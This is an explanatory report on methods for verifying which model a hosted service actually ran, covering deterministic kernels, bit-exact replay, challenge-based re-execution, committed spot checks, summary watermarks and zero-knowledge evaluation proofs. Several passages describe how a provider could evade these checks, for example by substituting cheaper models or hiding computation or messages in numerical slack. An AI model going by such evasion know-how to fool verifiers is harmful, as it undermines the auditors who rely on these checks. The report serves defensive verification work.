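A server can make answers repeatable by adding numbers in the same order regardless of its load, a property called batch invariance. Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant kernels for the three operations in a model that involve long sums. For attention, the usual method divides the stored text evenly among however many cores are free. With 1,000 stored tokens and four free cores, each core takes 250. The batch-invariant version uses a fixed piece size, such as 256 tokens, and puts the remaining 232 in a last, smaller piece, so the order of additions does not depend on the load. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

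Making inference deterministic slows the server down. In Thinking Machines Lab's test with Qwen3-8B, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds on the standard vLLM engine, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention kernel. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34% for SGLang, another widely used engine, with its two faster attention options. LMSYS recommended deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

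Averages can hide how much one request for a repeatable answer slows down other users. Gond and colleagues had SGLang process eleven requests together, only one of which needed a repeatable answer. The whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and output fell from 931 tokens per second to about 415. Their alternative, LLM-42, generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels and then recomputes them in blocks of fixed size, so that the additions happen in the same order each time. If a recomputed token differs, the system discards everything after the last match and continues from there. More than half of the requests needed no correction, and requests that don't need repeatable answers skip the check.

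DeepSeek built batch-invariant kernels into both training and serving for its V4 models. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes two attention kernels for generating text. One keeps each request's sum within a single group of cores, and the other spreads it over several groups to finish the last few requests sooner, but both add in the same order. DeepSeek describes the overhead as minimal overall and negligible for this step, though its discussion of the kernels gives no timings. If an outside measurement confirmed this, overhead would no longer be much of an argument against repeatable serving. DeepSeek says it did this work for debugging and stable training, so a developer may want such kernels even if no auditor asks for them.

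Batch invariance does not cover everything that varies on a server. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the repeatable modes of vLLM and SGLang by changing one condition at a time and comparing the models' raw scores for the next token. Each entry below gives the number of comparisons in which the scores matched bit for bit. All the vLLM and SGLang tests used FlashAttention 3 as the attention software.

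| Engine and mode | Model | Different batches | Prompt read in pieces | Token read instead of generated | Stored results reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | Llama 3.1 8B | 177 of 296 | 49 of 90 | 53 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | Llama 3.1 8B | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | Gemma 3 4B | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
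| SGLang, deterministic | Gemma 3 4B | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
| Vosti | Gemma 3 4B | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |

An engine that passed every test with Llama failed in every category with Gemma, partly because some of Gemma's layers use only a limited window of recent text. The attention software's method for handling that window depended on the longest request in the batch, so a long request could change the numbers computed for a short one in the same batch. A claim that an engine is deterministic should therefore specify the model and the conditions.

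Qin and colleagues built Vosti, an engine with a machine-checked proof that scheduling, batching and reuse of stored results cannot change a request's scores. The proof shows that the engine always gives a kernel the same inputs for the same text, and that the kernel performs the same operations on them in the same order. It applies to a single GPU with fixed software and assumes that the GPU compiler works as expected. Vosti's results matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, but it is slower than the default modes of the other two engines. The proof guarantees only that answers are repeatable, and Qin and colleagues point out that an engine that always returned zeros would also satisfy their definition.

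### Recording the conditions and replaying them

A provider could instead keep its fast kernels and record the conditions under which they ran. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) tests whether this is enough to reproduce the computation exactly. Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, intends the method for rival countries checking each other's compliance with an AI agreement. Checks that tolerate small numerical differences would leave these countries some room to hide messages or unreported work, and exact replay would remove it.

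Using unmodified vLLM and Hugging Face software, Cankaya repeated computations with Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM models at several precisions. The results were identical in every bit, with one kind of exception, when these conditions stayed the same:

- the type of GPU
- the exact weights, in the precision in which the provider ran them
- how the provider divided the model among GPUs
- the versions of the software and any custom kernels
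- the batch size at each pass through the model

Most of the factors that affect the result stay fixed while a server is running. The batch size changes constantly, but logging it takes only one whole number per pass. If a server reads some prompts while it is generating answers to others, it must also record which requests were at which stage and how long they were. In Cankaya's tests, the words in neighbouring requests never affected the result, so a verifier could presumably use dummy text in place of other users' prompts. Qin and colleagues warn of a possible exception in models that send each token to a few specialized sub-networks with limited capacity, where the other tokens in the batch can affect the computation.

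The failures involved some models quantized to integers. Qwen3 8B in one such format gave repeatable results with vLLM's usual kernel, but different results on each run with a fallback kernel that used atomic additions. Kimi-K2-Thinking, at 4-bit precision, was also unrepeatable because of atomic additions. These failures are consistent with Thinking Machines Lab's statement that running a language model requires no atomic additions, since another kernel did the same job without them. However, a verifier needs to check which kernel the provider used.

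Two A100 cards from different hosting companies gave identical results, as did two versions of the H100 and an H200. The A100 and the A40 did not match, although Nvidia sells both under the same generation name, so a log has to include the specific chip. On the A100, updating Nvidia's CUDA toolkit from version 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing, but updating from 11.8 to 12.1 changed the model's internal values by 1 to 5%.

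A verifier without the same chip cannot rely on replaying the log on another one and ignoring small discrepancies, because this can hide a wrong setting. When Cankaya replayed A100 results on an H100 and the reverse, changing the attention software produced a discrepancy about ten times the normal difference between the chips while the model was reading a prompt. In similar tests, a wrong batch size could not be distinguished from that normal difference.

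Cankaya's emulator reproduces a GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor. It imitates how each chip aligns and truncates numbers when multiplying matrices. For functions that the chip only approximates, such as exponentials, it looks up the chip's actual outputs in tables, one of which takes up 4 gigabytes. It also needs a catalogue of which kernel Nvidia's software selects for each matrix size, because Cankaya found no rule that predicts the choice.

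The emulator matched the values inside individual blocks of Qwen3-4B, a small model, on four types of GPU. Cankaya checked an attention block, the more complex kind, on a 4,000-token sequence on an A100 and found no differences among 71 million values. The emulation of the complete 36-layer model has matched only on the A100. On the H100, very short inputs sometimes triggered a proprietary kernel that the emulator does not cover, and in one operation 38% of the values then differed. The emulator does not yet handle training, chips from other makers or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token and include most leading models. Cankaya's inspection of one such model's code, though not a test, found no operation that the emulator lacks.

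Emulation is slow, so a verifier would check a random sample. If a fraction *p* of records is false and the verifier checks *k* of them independently, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If one record in 1,000 is false, a verifier who makes 3,200 checks has a 96% chance of catching at least one. Cankaya estimates that, for a model using 100 billion weights per token, the raw arithmetic for these checks would occupy about three large server processors for a day. With the emulator's overhead, it would take at least ten times as many processors. But the 3,200 checks come from 50 batches of 64 requests each. If a provider falsified whole batches, the verifier would effectively have only 50 independent checks, and if one batch in 1,000 were false, the chance of catching one would be about 5%. A verifier who expects this should sample more batches and check fewer requests from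 each.

Recording and invariance also differ in what the output reveals. With ordinary kernels, replaying a computation with a false batch size often changes the output bits, so an exact replay can expose requests that the provider secretly added to a batch. Batch-invariant kernels remove this evidence but simplify the log, which suits someone who only wants to check whether an answer came from the evaluated weights. The loss would matter to a treaty inspector looking for hidden computation, and Cankaya suggests that providers could be required to use kernels that preserve the evidence.

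### Settling disputes by re-execution

Re-running every request would at least double the cost of a service. Several companies have therefore designed systems that re-run a computation only when somebody questions it.

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that serves models through an interface like OpenAI's. The company running the model puts up a deposit. For each answer, it publishes an encrypted copy of the request and result, and a signed receipt that contains their hashes and identifies the model and type of GPU. For a limited time, anyone can challenge the answer. If someone does, a committee re-runs the request inside protected hardware, which keeps the user's text private, and compares the outputs byte by byte. If fewer than two thirds of the votes support the original answer, the company loses money from its deposit.

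The deposit is meant to make cheating unprofitable. If a false answer earns *G*, the penalty is *S* and the chance of a successful challenge is *π*, cheating loses money on average when

(1 − *π*)*G* < *πS*

A penalty 99 times the gain is therefore enough to deter fraud once the chance of a challenge exceeds 1%. This calculation assumes an honest committee. Alves and colleagues say that a single honest re-run can detect fraud, but punishing it takes a vote, and they assume that honest members hold at least two thirds of the committee's financial stake. If honest members held less, the committee could punish an operator who had done nothing wrong.

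In tests by Eigen Labs, the company behind EigenAI, 10,000 runs on two H100 machines gave matching hashes, including when the batch size varied by 20%. No outputs matched between an A100 and an H100, so EigenAI requires the operator and the committee to use the same type of chip. Faulty memory also caused mismatches until the engineers switched on error correction, which shows that an honest operator can fail a byte-for-byte check. The reported increase in latency was 1.8%, far below the slowdowns measured for vLLM and SGLang, but EigenAI uses a different engine and a different baseline. All the authors work at Eigen Labs, so this evidence comes only from the vendor.

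Verde, from the company Gensyn, gives the same job to two or more providers and guarantees the right result if at least one of them is honest. When the providers disagree, the client usually cannot repeat the whole job to find out who is right, so Verde narrows the dispute down to one small operation (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025).

Suppose two providers train a model from the same starting point and end with different weights. Each sends a referee the hashes of its intermediate states. The referee finds the last hash on which they agree and asks both to repeat the training between that hash and the next, with more closely spaced hashes. A few rounds of this narrow the dispute to a single training step. The providers then send hashes for every operation in that step, and the referee finds the first operation whose inputs match but whose outputs differ. The referee runs only that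 operation, such as one matrix multiplication, to see whose result is wrong. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. If the providers save 20 states in each round, they have to repeat less than 6% of the training.

The same method works for a disputed answer from a finished model. It requires honest providers to produce identical results, down to the bit, even on different GPUs, so Gensyn wrote a library called RepOps that fixes the order in which numbers are added. RepOps took less than 30% longer than standard software for large matrix multiplications, and around 60% longer for training or running a Llama model with about a billion weights. Gensyn reported these figures with co-authors at New York University and the investment firm a16z crypto, and the Llama model is far smaller than those in commercial use. Using two providers also doubles the computation.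 If every provider returns the same wrong answer, no dispute arises and the client accepts it.

### Agents and live websites

Exact replay is harder when the model is an agent that searches the web, runs programs or calls other services during a test, because the results become part of its next prompt. If a shop has changed a price since the original run, the agent reads different text and may act differently, even if the model itself is perfectly repeatable.

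To replay an agent's run, an evaluator has to save every tool response, including error messages, and feed it back to the model at the same point. This works only while the model repeats its earlier actions, because the recording contains no response for a new action, such as clicking on a different link. Testing the agent afresh is harder because it requires a copy of the websites, files and programs in their original state, along with the clock and any random seeds they use. Reproducing this environment may be harder than reproducing the model's own computation.

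A recorded response also shows only what the evaluator says the tool returned. Alves and colleagues allow a request to include a hash of outside documents and tool outputs, which prevents anyone from changing them later, but they leave signed logs of external calls to future work. Without a signature from the website or another trusted source, an evaluator could invent a page, and a replay could still confirm that the model acted on it as claimed.

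### What a match proves

An exact replay needs the weights, the full input including any system prompt, the sampling settings and seed, and the numerical conditions described above. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, but the developer of a closed model must either share them with the verifier or allow the replay to run on machines the developer controls. The verifier should also check the weights against a hash published at the time of the evaluation, to confirm that they are the ones that were evaluated.

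Matching text from a short answer is weak evidence of which model ran, because many different models would answer "4" to a simple sum. A match in every bit of the log-probabilities or internal values is far harder to get from other weights. Instead of having the provider store all of these values, Cankaya proposes keeping a hash of one late internal value, which depends on nearly everything the model computed before it.

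A full match shows that this computation, with these weights and inputs, gives this output. For a published evaluation, this can establish whether the stated model produced the recorded answers, and anyone can then grade those answers again. It does not show what other users received, because a provider could run the evaluated model for every logged request and a cheaper one for everybody else, and each replay would still match. A customer who has kept a prompt and its answer can ask for a replay of that exchange, but this check works only if the provider committed to its record of the exchange before knowing that anyone would ask.

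## Spot checks of records the provider commits to

Spot checks don't require the verifier to match the provider's chips and software as closely as an exact replay does. The provider saves a small record of each computation and commits to that record when sending the answer. The verifier later recomputes a random sample, allowing for ordinary rounding differences. This can give stronger evidence than testing answers alone, and it takes far less computation than mathematically proving every step.

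### Commit, sample and recompute

Most of the designs follow the same steps:

1. Commit: while the model answers, the provider records some of its internal values and sends a hash of the record along with the answer.
2. Challenge: the verifier then picks answers, or positions within an answer, at random.
3. Open: the provider reveals the chosen records, and the verifier checks them against the hash.
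4. Recompute: the verifier runs the promised model on the same prompt and answer.
5. Compare: the verifier accepts the record if its values differ from the recomputed ones by no more than honest hardware would cause.

A provider can commit to many records with a single hash by arranging them in a Merkle tree. It hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one value, the root, remains. To open one record out of 1,000 while keeping the other 999 private, the provider reveals that record and ten hashes from the tree, and the verifier uses them to recompute the root.

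Recomputing an answer is faster than generating it. A model has to run 500 times in sequence to generate 500 tokens, because each token depends on the ones before it. The verifier already has all 500 and can process them together. According to *DiFR*, this often lets it process three to five times as many tokens per second. Using the provider's text also keeps the two runs aligned. If the verifier's model would have chosen a different token at position 40, the verifier notes the difference and continues with the provider's token, so a near-tie between two tokens doesn't make the rest of the text diverge.

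### How many checks are enough

The formula for sampling replayed records applies here too. If a provider has altered 1% of its responses, 300 random checks will include at least one altered response with probability

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The chance of catching an altered response depends on the share of responses altered and hardly at all on the total number, so 300 checks work as well for a billion responses as for 100,000. If 0.01% of responses are altered, 300 checks have only a 3% chance of including one of them. Spot checks are therefore suited to catching widespread cost-cutting but will probably miss tampering with a few chosen answers.

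The calculation assumes that the provider cannot predict which records will be checked, because otherwise it could behave honestly only for those records. It also assumes that the records correspond to the answers customers received. As with exact replay, only someone who received an answer can confirm this. An auditor who poses as a customer can confirm it only for the auditor's own requests.

The third assumption is that each check detects the alteration. If a fraction *α* of responses is altered and a check recognizes a fraction *d* of those, the chance that *n* checks catch at least one is

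1 − (1 − *αd*)ⁿ

A check that recognizes half of the altered responses needs about 600 samples where a perfect one needs 300.

False alarms accumulate in the same way. If a check wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, an honest provider has a 95% chance of being flagged at least once in 300 checks. A verifier therefore needs either a check that almost never flags honest answers or a rule that requires several flags before concluding that the provider cheated.

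### Recording internal values

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) proposes a record that takes up about 8 bytes per token. At each token, Llama 3.1 8B computes 4,096 numbers in its last layer and uses them to score the possible next tokens. Once every 32 tokens, TOPLOC keeps only the 128 largest of these numbers, because rounding disturbs small numbers most. It stores the coefficients of a polynomial that passes through all 128 pairs of position and value, which take less space than the pairs. The verifier recomputes the layer, finds its own 128 largest numbers and checks whether the polynomial gives matching values at their positions.

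Computers store each of these numbers as a string of digits and an exponent, which gives the number's rough size. TOPLOC rejects a record if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the digits differ too much where the exponents agree. Honest runs on different GPUs and attention software differed in at most 28 exponents. Adding a hidden instruction to praise tacos changed at least 67 exponents, and using a different model changed at least 125.

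TOPLOC made no errors in these tests, which used four models with 8 to 70 billion weights. But Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds after analysing the errors of honest runs in the same experiments, so the perfect score might not hold for new models or hardware. The wide gap between honest and altered runs is more informative than the score.

A TOPLOC record also does not show which model wrote the text. A provider could let a cheaper model write an answer and then run the promised model once over the finished text to produce a valid record. By the figures in *DiFR*, processing finished text is several times cheaper than generating it, so the paper seems to go too far when it argues that the extra run would cost the provider as much as it hoped to save.

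Verifiers who use TOPLOC must be able to run the large model. In *SVIP*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to remove this requirement for customers who rent computing power from small, little-known providers. A platform trains several small networks for each large model. The provider runs the promised model on the prompt and uses one of the small networks to compress its last-layer values to about 4 kilobytes. The customer's network then uses the compressed values to predict a label that depends on the prompt and on a secret. Because the platform trained the networks on the promised model's values, another model's values should produce the wrong label. The check takes the customer less than a hundredth of a second.

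Sun and colleagues tested five models with 13 to 70 billion weights against six substitutes with up to 7 billion. Per query, SVIP wrongly flagged 3.0 to 4.4% of honest runs and accepted fewer than 3% of runs by substitutes. The paper calls the first figure the false negative rate and the second the false positive rate, the reverse of the usual convention. If errors on different queries are independent, combining the results of 30 queries reduces both error rates to less than one in 100,000.

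Ong and colleagues object that SVIP needs a trusted party to retrain the networks, and that a provider could learn secrets by posing as a customer. Sun and colleagues had anticipated this and proposed using a new secret after every few hundred queries and new networks after roughly 100 million.

A harder objection to answer is that a provider could run the promised model for the check and a cheaper one for the customer. In *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs*, Liu (2026) tested this strategy with 11 substitutes, and an SVIP-style check accepted them all. The experiment guaranteed this result, because the check always received genuine values from the promised model. The weakness is still real, because SVIP's compressed values describe the prompt and not the answer.

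In Liu's own design, published in April 2026, the provider commits to a record before the check begins. The design uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's internal values as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The provider records the 32 most active features at each position, puts them in a Merkle tree and sends the root with the answer. The verifier then opens random positions and compares them with reference values from 96 published test prompts. The data sent total 224 bytes per request. Computing time rose by 18.5% for single requests but by at most 2.1% in batches of 32.

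The method rejected all 17 substitutes, including some that Liu had trained to imitate the promised model's features, and flagged none of 112 honest runs on Qwen3 1.7B. None of those honest runs could have been flagged, because Liu had set the threshold at their highest score. The 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate, 2.6%, is a more useful figure. The largest model tested had 9 billion weights, far fewer than the 70-billion-weight models Liu gives as the motivation.

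The commitment fixes the record but does not prove that the record came from the answer the customer received. A provider could still run both models, commit to the genuine model's features, and return the other model's answer. On Liu's server this took 97% as long as honest service, so it would have saved little time, but Liu does not claim that the same would hold on other hardware.

*TensorCommitments* (2026) extends this kind of record to the model's middle layers, so the verifier checks selected layers instead of only the last one. This helps most when a provider approximates part of the computation instead of skipping it. The provider's overhead was below 1% on recent Qwen and Gemma models.

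### Using the answer as the record

*DiFR* describes a check that needs no extra record, because a shared random seed makes the answer itself almost predictable. Many serving programs sample a token by adding a random number *g* to each candidate's score and choosing the highest total:

*z*ᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ

Here *z*ᵢ is the raw score and *T* the temperature. The seed determines every *g*, so a verifier with the weights and the seed can work out which token should have won. The check measures how far the token *c* in the provider's answer fell short:

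*δ* = maxᵢ(*z*ᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ) − (*z*_c + *T* × *g*_c)

Suppose the temperature is one, "red" has a score of 5.0 and a random number of 0.2, and "blue" has 4.6 and 0.5. The totals are 5.2 and 5.1, so the verifier expects "red". If the provider returned "blue", *δ* is 0.1, which rounding could explain much more easily than a value of 3. The verifier caps extreme values and averages *δ* over many tokens.

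In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, so a provider has little freedom to let another model write the text. This closes the gap in TOPLOC. The check also resists a trick that defeats simpler tests based on the average probability of the answer's tokens. A provider can run a quantized model and adjust the temperature slightly to produce the expected average.

The verifier needs the weights, knowledge of the provider's sampling method, and the ability to set the seed. At a temperature of zero no seed is needed, so a customer can check an open model without help. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, lists Model Equality Testing as the only such check in its collection that a customer can run alone. A customer can also run DiFR alone at a temperature of zero.

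*DiFR* tried this on five public services for Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's answers were close to the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's resembled the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt format with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. A provider could also serve the right model only for requests at a temperature of zero, so passing does not show that ordinary traffic gets the right model.

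*DiFR* also describes a check that needs fewer tokens and uses a record of the model's internal values. The provider multiplies the last layer's values by a random matrix, which compresses them to a few numbers. The verifier does the same with its own values and measures the distance between the two results. This method needed 25 to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. It does not need a shared seed, but like TOPLOC, it cannot show which model wrote the text.

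### Checking a model whose weights stay secret

The verifier of a closed model cannot recompute its outputs. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) has the provider recompute them and prove the result. The provider first publishes a hash of the full-precision model. While serving, it logs the leading scores behind each token, which takes about 1 kilobyte per token even for the largest open models, and sends each answer with a commitment to the log. An auditor sends requests that look like ordinary traffic, then reveals their identity after receiving an answer and asks for a proof.

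The provider then runs the full-precision model over the same tokens and proves how far its probabilities are from the logged ones. The measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If one model gives two tokens 60% and 40% and the other gives them 50% each, the distance is 0.1. For Llama 3 70B served honestly at 16 bits, only 0.017% of tokens exceeded 0.1. With the much smaller Llama 3 8B in its place, 11% did. The auditor flags an answer if too many of its tokens exceed a set distance.

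Guo and colleagues aim to catch a provider that cheats on at least 10% of requests. If each audit detects only 1% of altered answers, the formula above gives a 95% chance of catching at least one altered answer in about 3,000 audits. To protect honest providers, they would act only after four flags among 3,000 daily audits. A cheating provider would then have about a 35% chance of being caught on any one day, and almost no chance of going a month without being caught.

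This scheme depends on a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 per request. Guo and colleagues tested only a few thousand honest requests, too few to observe such a rate, so they estimated it by fitting a curve to the most extreme scores. More data could change the estimate considerably. The logging slowed four models by no more than 1%. Guo and colleagues present the method as an alternative to trusted hardware, but their prototype ran the proofs inside a processor's enclave. The proofs took 400 to 900 times as long there as the original answers took on a GPU.

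*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) replaces the enclave with zero-knowledge proofs. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule. It serves answers with its normal software, which records the values that pass between operations. Afterwards it commits to this record and proves that a random sample of the operations is correct. Each proof starts from the recorded inputs of a single operation, so rounding errors do not build up across layers and the tolerance can be tight. In calibration on five models, the checks wrongly rejected none of about 1.85 million blocks of matrix multiplication and related operations.

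By default, Song's scheme guarantees only that less than half of the computational work is outside the tolerance and that less than half of the generated tokens break the sampling rule. If half of the operations are wrong, 105 random picks miss them all with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. The scheme derives the picks from a hash of the provider's own record, so a provider could discard an unlucky record and try again, but even 2⁶⁴ attempts would give it only a 2⁻⁴¹ chance of escaping detection. The scheme takes 105 samples from each of three groups (prompt processing, answer generation and token choices), or 315 in all. If an outside party supplies the randomness and users accept a larger error probability, 153 are enough. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% requires 2,073 samples and about 6.6 times as much work to produce the proof.

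Song argues that the usual ways of saving money, such as sending whole requests to a smaller model, affect far more than half the computation. A provider that mixed two models token by token could stay below the threshold, but it would have to keep both loaded and could save at most half the cost.

Speed is the larger obstacle. For Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, one proof with 153 samples took 450 seconds on a GPU. Song has not yet shown that this faster version of the proof keeps all the provider's secrets hidden. A test on a 30-billion-weight model covered only part of the scheme and did not hide the weights.

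With either design, a successful check supports a published score only if the evaluators recorded the same commitment when they ran their tests.

### Services that hide their reasoning

Many services hide a model's reasoning steps and show a short summary instead. The designs for open models cannot easily check such a service, because the hidden steps are part of the input from which the model wrote its answer. SUMMARK, the method Zhang, Sun and colleagues describe in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (October 2026), uses the summary to carry evidence and involves no commitment or recomputation.

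Before a model goes into service, the auditor uses a secret key to choose about 30% of the vocabulary for it, with a different selection for each model. The auditor then trains a small add-on that makes the model favour those tokens when it writes summaries. Later, the auditor counts the favoured tokens in a summary and compares the count with what is normal for that model:

*Z* = (*C* − *μ*)/*σ*

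*C* is the number of favoured tokens in the summary, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of that number for genuine summaries of the same length. If *μ* is 110 and *σ* is 8, a summary with 70 favoured tokens scores (70 − 110)/8 = −5 and probably came from elsewhere.

Zhang and colleagues tested four models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, SUMMARK detected 97.5% to 100% of substitutions on average, depending on the subject, and 87% for the hardest pair of models. Deleting words or reordering sentences made almost no difference. Translating the summaries into another language and back cut average detection on mathematics to 79%. In the worst case, a substitute trained on genuine summaries passed 63% of the time.

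The method certifies only the summary, so a provider could use the promised model to write the summary and a cheaper model to write the answer. The method also does not check how many hidden tokens a customer is billed for. *From Models to Services* describes another design, CoIn, in which the provider commits to fingerprints of the hidden tokens so that an auditor can check their number and relevance. CoIn detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts or fabricated reasoning.

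### A lower-precision copy of the same model

A quantized copy is much harder to detect than a different model because its internal values are only slightly off and it usually picks the same tokens. In *DiFR*'s tests, minor changes often left more than 95% of tokens identical, and an answer in which every token matches contains no evidence of a change. Differences in an honest provider's software and hardware look similar. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average *δ* was 0.05 for a 4-bit copy and 0.06 for an honest 16-bit run on Hugging Face's software, not counting tokens that the verifier's sampling rules excluded. *DiFR* removed the Hugging Face runs from its main baseline, and counting them as honest would have made quantization harder to detect.

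The table compares the designs with reported results for this case. The rows use different units, so comparisons within a row are more meaningful than comparisons between rows. For DiFR, the entries are the number of tokens after which an altered batch scored higher than an honest one at least 99.5% of the time. The "8-bit cache" is a copy in which only the stored intermediate results have lower precision.

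| Design | Lower-precision copy | Different model |
|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | 8-bit: small margin in preliminary tests | All rejected |
| DiFR, tokens only | 4-bit: 300 tokens; 8-bit cache: 3,000 | No figure |
| DiFR, internal values | 4-bit: 2 tokens; 8-bit cache: 8 | No figure |
| IMMACULATE | 8-bit: 1.3 to 10.3% of requests flagged | 42 to 99% flagged |
| FlashProve-Next | 68 to 100% of the cost outside tolerance | About 100% |
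| SUMMARK | 8-bit: 4 to 99.9% detected; 4-bit: 34 to 100% | 87 to 100% detected |

TOPLOC's difficulty comes partly from its fixed threshold. *DiFR* reports that a classifier trained on the same kind of record detected 4-bit copies within a few tokens. Matching the provider's chip and software also helps, because it removes most of the variation between honest runs. The lower figure for FlashProve-Next counts only the quantized multiplications that fail, while the higher one also counts operations with errors shortly after them. Both exceed the 50% threshold, but a provider that quantized only part of the model might stay below it.

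SUMMARK detected 8-bit copies of three models at least 91% of the time but performed poorly on the smallest, Qwen2.5 1.5B. Its training can include a step that makes summaries from quantized copies look different, so the result may not carry over to ordinary text. In their main experiments, Sun and colleagues and Liu used different models as substitutes rather than quantized copies. Liu also counted variation between two number formats as honest, so that test is designed to tolerate at least some changes in precision.

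An auditor needs many more spot checks if each one is unlikely to detect a substituted model. If a provider serves an 8-bit copy for 1% of requests and a check of one of those requests detects the copy 1.3% of the time, the auditor needs about 23,000 checks for a 95% chance of at least one detection, compared with 300 if checks always detected the copy.

### Who needs the weights, and what has been used

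TOPLOC and DiFR require the verifier to have the model's weights and the complete input, including any hidden system prompt and reasoning. An open model with a known prompt meets this requirement. The developer of a closed model would have to give all of this to a trusted auditor or run the checks itself. Internal checks can catch faults such as the Claude serving bugs of 2025, but outsiders would have to trust the developer to report the results accurately.

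SVIP's customers do not need the weights, but the platform that trains the networks does. SUMMARK's auditor needs trusted access to each model once, before it goes into service, and the provider has to install the add-on. A closed developer reveals the least under IMMACULATE and FlashProve-Next. For IMMACULATE, the developer publishes a hash and, for audited answers, the distances between the two sets of probabilities. FlashProve-Next requires a commitment and upper limits on the model's size, and those limits still give competitors a rough idea of its scale.

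TOPLOC has the clearest record of practical use. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a language model trained using text generated on computers the organizers did not control. Validators checked the TOPLOC records up to 100 times faster than contributors had generated the text, and could check a random sample instead of every batch. Contributors earned rewards for valid batches and penalties for invalid ones. Separate checks covered how contributors had sampled the tokens, which TOPLOC alone cannot verify. The weights were open and the contributors had agreed to the rules, whereas a customer of a closed commercial service has no access to the weights and no such agreement with the provider.

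DiFR's temperature-zero check has been run on live services, but without the providers' participation. DiFR software that works with the vLLM engine has also been released. The evidence for SVIP, Liu's feature traces, IMMACULATE, FlashProve-Next and SUMMARK comes from experiments on machines or models the researchers controlled.

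## Zero-knowledge proofs of evaluation results

A developer can keep its weights secret and still prove that they produced a benchmark score. It publishes a commitment to the weights, runs the test and attaches a zero-knowledge proof to each answer. Anyone can then check that the committed weights produced the answer, without seeing the weights or repeating the computation. A full proof covers every step of the computation, while a spot check covers a sample of the steps. These proofs long took too much computing time to be practical for any language model that people use, but two systems published in November 2026 have cut that time to less than a hundred times what it takes to run the model.

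### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

If a proof system is complete, a developer that did the computation correctly can always produce a proof that the verifier accepts. If it is sound, a developer that did a different computation has practically no chance of producing one. If it is zero-knowledge, the verifier learns nothing from the proof except that the claim is true. To establish zero knowledge, cryptographers describe a program that does not know the weights but may choose the random challenges in advance, and show that its proofs look exactly like real ones. The verifier could therefore extract the same information from a proof made without the weights as from a real one.

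A short proof can cover billions of multiplications because the prover encodes the record of the computation in polynomials, so that a certain equation between them is true only if every step was correct. Two different polynomials rarely have the same value at a random point, so the verifier can test the equation at one such point instead of checking every step. Suppose a prover claims that (*x* + 2)(*x* + 3) equals *x*² + 5*x* + 7. At *x* = 10 the left side is 156 and the right side is 157, so the claim is false. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points. With a degree of one million and 2¹²⁴ points to choose from, a false claim passes the test with a probability of at most about 5 × 10⁻³².

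The prover must commit to the polynomials before learning which point the verifier will test. A zkSNARK is a short proof that needs no back-and-forth between prover and verifier. The prover computes the test point from a hash of its own commitments, so it can publish the proof once and anyone can check it years later.

### From secret weights to a published score

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, built a pipeline that goes from the weights to the score and on to the deployed model:

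1. The developer publishes a hash of its weights.
2. A software toolkit called ezkl converts the model into an arithmetic circuit, a fixed list of operations on whole numbers. It also produces a large proving key for the developer and a small verification key for everyone else.
3. The developer runs each test question through the model and proves that the committed weights turn this question into this answer. The weights enter the proof as a secret input.
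4. The developer combines the results into a score.
5. The developer publishes an attestation containing the score, the proofs, the verification key and the hash.
6. A user who later doubts an answer from the service can ask the developer to prove that weights with the same hash produced it.

Models compute with fractions, so the conversion to a circuit scales every value up and rounds it to a whole number. With a scale of 100, a weight of 0.257 becomes 26 and an input of 1.5 becomes 150. Their product, 3,900, represents 0.39, while the exact answer is 0.3855. A larger scale reduces the error, but the proof then requires more computation.

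The simplest way to combine the results is to publish all the proofs together. Readers check each proof, confirm that no question is missing, and count the correct answers using the answer key. Publishing the proofs reveals all the model's answers, which a competitor could use to train a copy. To hide the answers, the developer can instead publish a single proof that all the individual proofs are valid, share the same hash and give a score of, say, 62%.

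Hiding the answers also removes evidence that outsiders might want. South and colleagues give the example of facial recognition, where good overall accuracy can conceal much worse results for some groups of people. Anyone could find this disparity if the answers were published, but not from a proof of the overall accuracy alone.

Some tests are harder to grade inside a proof than others. For a multiple-choice question, the proof only has to compare two letters. For a programming test such as HumanEval, a proof that hides the model's programs would have to cover each token in the right order and then the execution of the finished program.

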